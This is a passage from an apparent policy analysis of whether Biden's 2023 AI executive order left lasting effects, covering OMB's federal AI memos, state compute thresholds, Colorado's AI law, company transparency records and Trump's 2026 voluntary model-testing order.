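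| | Trump's 2020 order | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | A "responsible official" at each agency | A chief AI officer | A chief AI officer |
| Public list of AI uses | Yes, every year | Yes, with risky uses marked | Yes, every year |
| Safeguards | General principles for all uses | Specific practices for uses that affect rights or safety | Specific practices for "high-impact" uses |
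| AI that breaks the rules | Agencies plan to fix or retire it | Agencies stop using it from December 2024 | Agencies stop using it, with a year to comply |
| Notice to people affected | No specific duty | Yes | Only in pilot projects, where possible |
| Choice of a human instead | No | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilot projects, where possible |
| Human review and appeal | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |

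OMB removed most of the duties to tell people about AI. Under M-24-10, agencies had to describe their risky AI uses to the public in plain language. If AI led an agency to deny someone a benefit or flag a transaction as fraudulent, the agency had to tell the person affected. Agencies also had to check whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups. M-25-21 does not generally require any of this, although agencies must still record possible effects on civil rights and plan how to limit them.

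OMB also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. The list no longer includes election systems, tenant screening or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Small pilot projects are now exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them.

Some published comparisons exaggerate the changes. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) treats the "unacceptable impediment" test for waivers as more permissive than Biden's, but Biden's memo, M-24-10, has the same words. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) counts public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, but M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver.

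Copied safeguards protect people only if agencies apply them. Langevin reviewed the plans four agencies published under the new memo. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had granted waivers. A small agency that supervises offenders was still working out how to issue waivers. Langevin expects agencies with less money and technical skill to fall behind.

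### How much of the continuity comes from Biden

Trump's 2020 order explains some of what the memos share. Its text in the Federal Register already includes annual public inventories, a responsible official at each agency, and the choice to fix or retire AI that breaks the rules. Trump also instructed OMB to plan common guidance for all agencies.

Congress then wrote much of this into law. In M-25-21, OMB says the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue a memo, and it cites the later Advancing American AI Act for the duty to keep inventories. Congress also directed OMB to consider the principles of Trump's 2020 order when writing its guidance, according to notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. Agencies would therefore have had inventories and some kind of OMB guidance in 2025 even if Biden had never signed the 2023 order.

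Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that the duty to list government AI systems has continued since 2020, while the duty to tell people about them arrived in 2024 and disappeared in 2025. Inventories had a statute and support from both parties, whereas the notice requirement had only Biden's memo, which helps explain why the inventories lasted.

The chief AI officer role owes more to Biden. At least 57 agencies had appointed an officer by July 2024, according to Brookings, and M-25-21 lets agencies keep their current officers. The "responsible official" in the 2020 order might have grown into a similar job, but the order set no rank for that official and assigned mainly coordination duties. Trump's White House changed what it wanted from the officers, describing them in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk as "change agents and AI advocates".

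The safeguards for risky uses are the clearest lasting effect. Trump's 2020 order asked agencies to make sure their AI was safe, accurate and monitored, but it did not require an impact assessment or a test before deployment. Many experts recommended such requirements by 2025, so OMB's staff might well have added them that year even without M-24-10. But the staff would have had to write them from scratch, and would probably have written fewer.

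Having a text ready also saved time. Biden's OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, took public comments and finished almost five months later. Trump's OMB took ten weeks to finish its replacement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the IAPP that agencies could refine what they had been working on and did not need to "throw everything out".

### Gaps that later drafters inherit

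A policy that reuses an earlier text can also carry over its gaps. M-24-10 exempted federal grants from its required safeguards, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to cover them. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, note that M-25-21 does not cover grants either.

Public housing officials used federal crime-prevention grants to buy security cameras, and some then tracked their own tenants with facial recognition and used the recordings to justify evictions. The grant program had no rule against this. The housing department later banned automated surveillance in new grants, but few other programs have set limits. Bateyko and Levy found 407 grant opportunities between 2009 and 2024 that funded AI or encouraged its use, and only nine had conditions or judging criteria specific to AI.

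The administration might have left grants out of the new memo even if it had not copied from M-24-10, because it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and had little reason to extend the safeguards to grants. Still, anyone who starts from an existing document is less likely to notice what it omits.

At least one grant-making office voluntarily borrowed from the memo M-24-10. In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice offered money for research on AI in criminal justice and required applicants to identify risks to safety and rights. Bateyko and Levy trace that phrasing to the memo.

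### The national security memorandum of June 2026

Neither OMB memo covers AI in national security systems. Biden addressed those in October 2024 in a separate memorandum that the 2023 order had called for, as the Council on Foreign Relations explained. That memorandum formally outlasted the order by more than sixteen months, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

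Some readers saw a sharp break. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from careful governance to fast adoption, and the privacy group EPIC made the same judgment in the title of its article, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Michael Horowitz, who held a senior Pentagon post on emerging technology under Biden, disagreed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect security agencies. Their main example is the principle that human commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI.

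Horowitz knows the subject well, but he served in the administration whose policy he thinks survived. Even if he is right, this continuity is weak evidence of a lasting effect. He writes that experts from both parties had argued for human accountability for years, which could explain why it appears in both memoranda. Nguyen also points to a real change in who tests frontier models. Biden sent the testing through NIST, a civilian agency, while Trump's memorandum moves it into the security agencies and makes it part of their contracts with AI companies.

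Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks the memorandum is more careful than Trump's earlier AI policies, but attributes the change to events in 2026, mainly the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Those events could have produced the same caution even if Biden had never issued a memorandum.

One instruction in NSPM-11 is better evidence of reuse than any of these resemblances. Trump gave officials 90 days to write rules for AI in national security systems and asked them to keep those rules as consistent as possible with the rules for other agencies, such as M-25-21. If they did, safeguards that Biden's OMB drafted for civilian agencies may now also shape the rules for military and intelligence systems.

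### The threshold of 10^26 operations

State legislators also borrowed from the 2023 order. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also appears in the 2023 order. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because most people who write about AI mention only floating-point operations.

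SB 53's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already used the phrase in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, so the order's wording probably reached the new law through that bill. The order's compute threshold probably reached New York's RAISE Act in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million, a cost test that was in SB 1047 but not in the 2023 order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

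The order's influence on the number itself is harder to establish. In July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. The order's drafters and California's drafters could both have taken the number from the same small group of experts.

But those experts had not settled on one number. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Without the 2023 order, a drafter in California could reasonably have chosen either. The order probably made 10^26 the easier choice for American legislators, because the largest developers already had to report under it and nobody needed to defend a new number. Neither state's law gives a reason for the figure, so a first-hand account from someone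 who drafted SB 1047 or SB 53 would help settle whether the order influenced the choice.

Legislators would probably have used computing power as a measure anyway. A group of experts that Newsom had asked for advice reported in June 2025 that training compute was the most attractive of the cost-based measures, though best combined with others. SB 53 does this by applying its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The order therefore probably contributed only the exact number and phrase. This has some value, because developers can use one definition in both states, but much less than if the order had led to the laws themselves.

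Neither state copied the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, although such models could pose serious risks at a much smaller size.

California copied the order's threshold into a statute, which also made it harder to update as hardware and algorithms improve. The Commerce Department could have replaced the threshold in the order without Congress. California's technology department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definition.

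Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency determines which models are advanced enough for review, according to Klare. Federal officials therefore did not simply return to the old threshold when they became interested in testing.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado is an unusual test because it replaced its AI Act before the act took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but immediately asked legislators to revise it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, replaced it in May 2026. No company had to comply with the original duties, so the act could have a lasting effect only through its text and the political fight over it.

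The original act covered AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems would also have had to assess the systems' effects, notify people, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

Loring and Ramsden (2026), in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, describe the replacement that a state working group drafted in March 2026. The group dropped the duty of care, impact assessments, risk management programs, annual reviews and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. People would still receive notice before a company used an automated system on them, further notice after an unfavorable decision, and human review if they asked for it. The law that legislators passed in May similarly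 kept notice, explanation and human review but dropped the duty of care.

The draft was broader than the original act in one respect. It covered any computer process that uses personal information and materially influences an important decision. That would include many simple scoring or ranking tools whose users had assumed the original act did not apply to them.

In replacing their earlier policies, OMB kept impact assessments and dropped general notice, while Colorado kept notice and dropped impact assessments. It would therefore be hard to predict from a policy's text alone which parts will survive a reversal, since much depends on what the successors object to. In Colorado, small businesses and school districts had complained about the cost of compliance, and a notice costs less than a risk management program.

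The surviving rights are not distinctive enough to show that the drafters took them from the original act. European data protection law has given people rights over some automated decisions since 2018, and Loring and Ramsden describe the draft as closer to a privacy law than to the AI rules it would replace. A Colorado legislator in 2026 could have written something similar without the original act to work from.

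However, the original act's effective date mattered more than its text. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, so doing nothing would have left companies with the full set of duties. Opponents needed a majority to pass something else, whereas in a state with no AI law they could have won by blocking a bill. This gave supporters of regulation a chance to bargain for notice and human review. Without the 2024 act, Colorado might easily have had no such law in 2026. Biden's order gave its supporters no comparable advantage, because Trump could revoke it alone and did not have to replace it.

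Legislators in other states had considered similar laws before Colorado changed course. In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a duty of care for high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. Texas legislators began with a similar proposal but removed most of it before passing a narrower law. Colorado may not have been the source of either bill, because lawmakers from several states had been working on AI legislation together, and Connecticut's Senate had passed a closely related bill about two weeks before Colorado's legislature acted.

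The Colorado act also became a target for opponents of state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws, and it cited Colorado's as an example of a law that forces companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. Loring and Ramsden say this created a risk of litigation for any state that kept the original design. That risk gave legislators elsewhere who had considered copying the act a new reason not to.

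A text can also spread widely without ever being law. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the 2023 order. According to Loring and Ramsden, it appeared in executive orders, state legislation and requirements for federal contractors within 18 months, and legislators in Colorado and Texas offered companies some legal protection for following it. Its spread weakens the argument that a text must first be in force to become a useful template. Supporters of a short-lived law have a better case when, as in Colorado, its opponents had to pass another law to get rid of it.

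## Whether expectations of transparency survived

NIST's framework was voluntary, and so were the promises on safety and openness that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that revoking the 2023 order did not undo these promises. The promises offer a way to check whether companies kept disclosing information after the federal government stopped requiring it.

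Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House listed eight commitments for the September group. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, study harms to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, namely what the systems could and couldn't do and which uses were appropriate.

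These promises came before the 2023 order, which the White House said "built on" them. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 earlier still, in March 2023. If companies still publish safety reports, they may be continuing a practice that began before the order. The order required only confidential reports, so it could have encouraged public reporting only indirectly.

### Compliance before the revocation

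Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

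The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34 percent.

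A company could have kept its promise and still scored low. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did, and describing security measures in detail can help attackers. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Labeling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that made no images or audio received full marks.

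All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with AISI. Other developers had answered the Commerce Department's mandatory survey under the 2023 order, but their answers were secret.

The study doesn't show how much the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, many of the highest scorers would have done much the same without signing. The evidence also stops three weeks before Trump revoked the order, so it can serve only as a baseline for what happened next.

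### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a longer period. It gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newest edition, from December 2025, differs from the earlier two.

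| Edition | Average score | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers, from public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The averages were low in the month Biden signed the 2023 order, higher while it was in force and low again after Trump revoked it. Changes in method could have produced this pattern even if the order had no effect. In 2024 the researchers let companies write their own reports, and companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for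 last place.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. This lowered the average score, because reports the researchers had to compile themselves scored about half as high as those from companies. The refusals are a sign that companies felt less pressure to be open, although some companies that refused were new to the index or said they were too busy.

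Comparing the same companies over time removes some of these problems. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven did worse in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95, so a willing company could still score well under the stricter indicators. Anthropic fell five points from 2024 to 2025 but was still ten points above its 2023 score.

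The strongest evidence of a decline comes from indicators that did not change. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. Meta listed the kinds of requests that Llama 2 should refuse, but did not do so for Llama 4, for which it also published no technical report. OpenAI explained in GPT-4's system card how it warned, suspended or banned people who misused the model, but disclosed much less about enforcement in the card for o3.

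Wan and colleagues link these losses to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Competition gives companies a reason to keep secrets whoever is president, so the decline is poor evidence that the revocation made them less open. Much of the index also covers matters the order did not address, such as the sources of training data and the energy used in training.

The index and the order do overlap on computing power. Whether a developer had to report under the order depended on how many operations it used to train a model, so the largest developers had to know that number and be ready to tell the government. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, published the number. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help competitors work out its methods. Companies that had to give the government this information in private did not get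 used to publishing it.

Disclosure improved after the revocation in one area, how companies protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues had found the least evidence on this subject, but eight of the 13 companies disclosed this information for the index. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the new disclosures to the index. Asking companies a specific question and publishing the answers apparently produced more disclosure than the general promise in the 2023 commitments.

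### Late and missing safety reports

Late January to the end of July 2025 is the best period for testing whether companies had formed a habit. The federal reporting duty had ended, the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and California had not yet passed SB 53. The test is imperfect because companies knew that the EU rules were coming.

Several well-known developers published safety information late or not at all in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling the release experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August.

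Not all of these cases are broken promises. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that they did not apply to GPT-4.1. xAI had never signed them. Google's delay is harder to excuse, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models available at the time. Google and xAI both published eventually, after critics complained about the delays, but they may have intended to publish anyway.

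Other developers kept publishing system cards with new models. OpenAI published one with o3 in April, and Anthropic published one with Claude 4 in May. Wan and colleagues found that both companies tested for risks before release, reported the results at release and gave some evidence that their safeguards worked. Only two of the other 11 companies in the index, IBM and AI21 Labs, published risk results in time, and only IBM showed that its safeguards were effective.

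Some companies kept up the practice without a legal duty, but it was far from universal, and companies that neglected it faced little besides criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the most open about safety before the order, so it is hard to credit the order with their behavior in 2025.

### Disclosure that laws now require

Leading developers still publish a great deal. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns developers' model cards into trading cards so that readers can compare them and look for gaps. It covers recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed the level of risk at which they would take action.

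But in 2026 the law requires much of this transparency. Since January, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, which are due to take effect in January 2027.

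The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues say they require little disclosure to the public, apart from a summary of each model's training data. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which encourages them to publish more. The code seems to have influenced what some companies write. For example, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, in line with the code.

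Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher in the 2025 index than those that did not. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, judged that it came too late to have caused this difference. More open companies were probably just more willing to sign.

A system card from 2026 is therefore weak evidence that companies feel bound by a norm, because its publisher may just be obeying the law. Companies had also promised to produce safety frameworks before these laws and separately from the 2023 order, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The new laws may also weaken the 2023 commitments. Companies had said they would follow those commitments only until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so a company could now argue that part of its promise has expired.

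Disclosure that the laws don't require would be better evidence of a norm. SB 53 doesn't require developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. If many of them publish one anyway, without a customer or a foreign regulator demanding it, they probably think others expect it. The same is true of large developers that disclose more than they have to. For example, the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 credit Britain's testing institute with finding particular vulnerabilities, which is probably more detail than these laws require.

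### The unpublished federal testing framework

The federal government has become more secretive about AI testing than the companies are. The June 2026 order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for the voluntary review of new models. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

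Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see many government records. It sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

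The government soon released 132 pages of records. Protect Democracy gave a copy to the AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus, who said they revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of document. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

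Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter, dated 30 October. Officials had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The officials cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

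Some secrecy may be justified, because a description of how the government tests a model's hacking abilities could help someone evade the tests. That risk doesn't clearly justify hiding which companies take part. Biden's officials had also kept developers' reports secret, but anyone could see in the 2023 order what developers had to report. The public could read the June 2026 order, but not the detailed terms that companies were supposed to follow. The administration had also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

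Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary policy. Liu (2026) argues in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that, officially, only public scrutiny and concern for their reputation can push companies to follow the framework. If outsiders don't know which companies agreed to take part or what they agreed to do, a company can stop cooperating without damaging its reputation.

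An unpublished framework also can't serve as a template for other governments. Liu describes how NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014 spread into federal audits and then into laws in Ohio, Utah and other states. Those laws give companies some protection from data-breach lawsuits if they follow recognized standards such as NIST's. State legislators could refer to the framework because NIST had published it.

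### Whether complaints about secrecy show an expectation

Supporters of the 2023 order could reply that the protests over the framework are a lasting effect of the order. People complain about secrecy mainly when they expect openness, and a norm can exist even when the government violates it. This reply has some force because supporters of both parties complained. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September 2026. At least one critic also had the earlier policy in mind. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) complained about the secrecy and called the review "more or less the exact same plan" that Biden's administration had worked out in 2023.

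But long before 2023, Americans expected the government to publish its rules. The Freedom of Information Act dates from 1966, and Protect Democracy would have had the same right to sue if Biden had never signed an order on AI. Allen explains the lawsuit by appealing to oversight by Congress and the public, and to the administration's record of retaliating against companies. Neither argument depends on the 2023 order. AI was also much more prominent in 2026 than in 2023, which could explain why so many groups cared about a seven-page document.

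The administration's secrecy is equally poor evidence that the order failed to create a norm on AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the federal government's backlog of information requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took almost six months on average to answer a simple one. An administration that is slow to release records on many subjects would probably have resisted releasing these too, whatever its predecessor had done about AI.

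To test whether the 2023 order led to the complaints, a researcher could check whether the groups cited what Biden's officials had published, or ask the groups' staff why they expected the framework to be public. The researcher could also check whether other unpublished security policies drew similar complaints. If they did, the order would be an unlikely explanation.

People who expect transparency also need some way to make officials provide it. By early November, three months of protest and a lawsuit had produced a list of the records the administration was withholding and 132 pages that revealed little.

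## Whether the 2023 order made the 2026 testing order possible

The White House has kept its testing framework secret, but it published the order that called for it. Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, about sixteen months after revoking Biden's 2023 order. It invites AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. If Biden's order moved the Overton window, the effect should be visible in Trump's order, because he rejected Biden's policy and later adopted one that many people thought resembled it.

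### From Mythos to the September accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said that in a few weeks it had used a preview version to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers. It withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected technology companies and banks under a program called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

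By early May the White House was considering an order on vetting new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models might reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and works.

Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off a few hours before. The draft order would have let companies give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign against the order by Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would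 not oppose the draft. He then warned Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

Twelve days later Trump signed an almost identical order without a ceremony. POLITICO found one important change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer". Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, called it a "very small" concession.

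The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies involved must develop a classified set of tests for this. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for AI models.

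On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

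### How to choose between explanations

At least four explanations fit this sequence. The 2023 order may have made politicians more willing to have the government test models. The shock of Mythos may have been enough to produce the 2026 order on its own. Conservative activists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who wants strict AI rules, may have pushed the White House into acting. Or Mythos may have led the White House to act, while testing that began under Biden shaped what it did and how fast.

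Process tracing, the method researchers used to study Germany's lobby register, is designed for single events like this one. The researcher works out what each explanation predicts about the steps leading to a decision, then looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not.

Political scientists use "hoop tests", which can rule an explanation out but can't confirm it. For example, if activists caused the White House to plan an order, they must have been pressing for one before the planning began. Showing that they were would not prove that they caused it. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as a memo in which a White House drafter recommended copying AISI's testing agreements, would strongly support an explanation, but its absence proves little.

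Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the earlier policy did and did not influence the June order, and that such a memo would become public 20 percent of the time if the policy had mattered and 1 percent of the time if it had not. Finding the memo would move the odds from even to twenty to one in favor of influence. Not finding it would only move them to about four to five, because there would be no public memo 80 percent of the time even if the policy had mattered, compared with 99 percent if it had not.

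| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it over the others |
|---|---|
| Lasting effect of the 2023 order | Officials cited it as a precedent, or drafters used its distinctive terms |
| Shock of Mythos | Planning began after April 2026 and concentrated on hacking |
| Pressure from conservative activists | Planning followed their demands, and the text moved toward them |
| Mythos caused the decision, earlier testing shaped it | The timing and subject follow Mythos, but the method comes from existing agreements |

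### Why the White House acted in 2026

Mythos explains the timing of the June order well. Trump signed nothing like it during his first fifteen months back in office, but his staff were planning such an order within about a month of Anthropic's announcement of the model. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the order directly to Mythos. Anyone who credits only the 2023 order would have to explain why it had no such effect until that spring.

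The June order's scope also suggests that officials did not set out to revive Biden's policy. Its definition of a covered model depends only on hacking, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of human control. Officials reviving that policy would have had little reason to leave out biological weapons, which CAISI was already testing for.

The Treasury Department's role is even stronger evidence for the Mythos explanation. Trump put Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. This puzzled an industry source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), because two other agencies usually do such work. CSIS suggests that the choice reflects the importance of protecting banks and Bessent's own activity since April. Biden's order had asked Treasury for a report on how banks could manage AI security risks but gave it no comparable job, so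 only the Mythos explanation would have led anyone to expect Treasury to run the clearinghouse.

One report suggests that Mythos was not the only cause. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who described a separate framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One source said work on it had begun before Mythos came out, which would mean some officials already wanted more security testing. But the framework does little to show that the 2023 order was the reason, because it covers systems for the government's own use and is led by the Pentagon, while Biden had relied on a civilian agency to test frontier models.

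The White House would probably have become similarly alarmed soon even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model "to trigger panic", but reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched its abilities. Progress at several companies made some federal response likely in 2026, regardless of what Biden had done in 2023.

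Activists have a weaker claim to have started the process. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. It was published in the week of the cancelled ceremony, about two weeks after The New York Times reported that an order was under consideration. Some signers may have lobbied privately before then, but the order's text never moved toward their demands. They wanted mandatory vetting, but the May draft made it voluntary and the June version shortened it.

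Activists may still have helped to revive the order after 21 May. Bannon told POLITICO that the White House technology office "will only respond when you put pressure on it", though like other advocates he had reason to play up his campaign's effect. A Future of Life Institute poll, which Kahn reported the day after the cancellation, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for AI rules, but CSIS also describes strong public support for regulation. But the cut to 30 days, which satisfied Sacks, could alone explain the revival, and no published account establishes what changed Trump's mind.

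### What the order took from earlier testing

The case for a lasting effect is stronger when it rests on the order's form. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told POLITICO that Trump was setting up voluntary security evaluations before release, and said "that is the thing that the Biden administration was doing."

Khan, like Horowitz, has a stake in finding that his former employer's policies survived. He is right about the resemblance, but Biden's officials did that testing under AISI's agreements with companies, not under the 2023 order.

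| | 2023 order | AISI's agreements of August 2024 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Each company's major new models | Those the NSA's director judges advanced enough at hacking |
| What the government receives | Reports, including results of the company's own tests | Access to models before and after release | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
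| Main risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of human control | Several, including biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Lead agency | Commerce | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |

The June order has much more in common with the agreements than with the 2023 order. Biden's order regulated "dual-use foundation models", a phrase that Trump's order does not use. Nothing in the 2023 order served as a template for the June order in the way that sentences from M-24-10 did for M-25-21.

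The agreements probably did influence the White House's choice. By the time Trump signed, five leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models. CSIS therefore describes the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies. Will LaRivee, one of the experts in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), similarly thought the order arguably formalized what was already under way.

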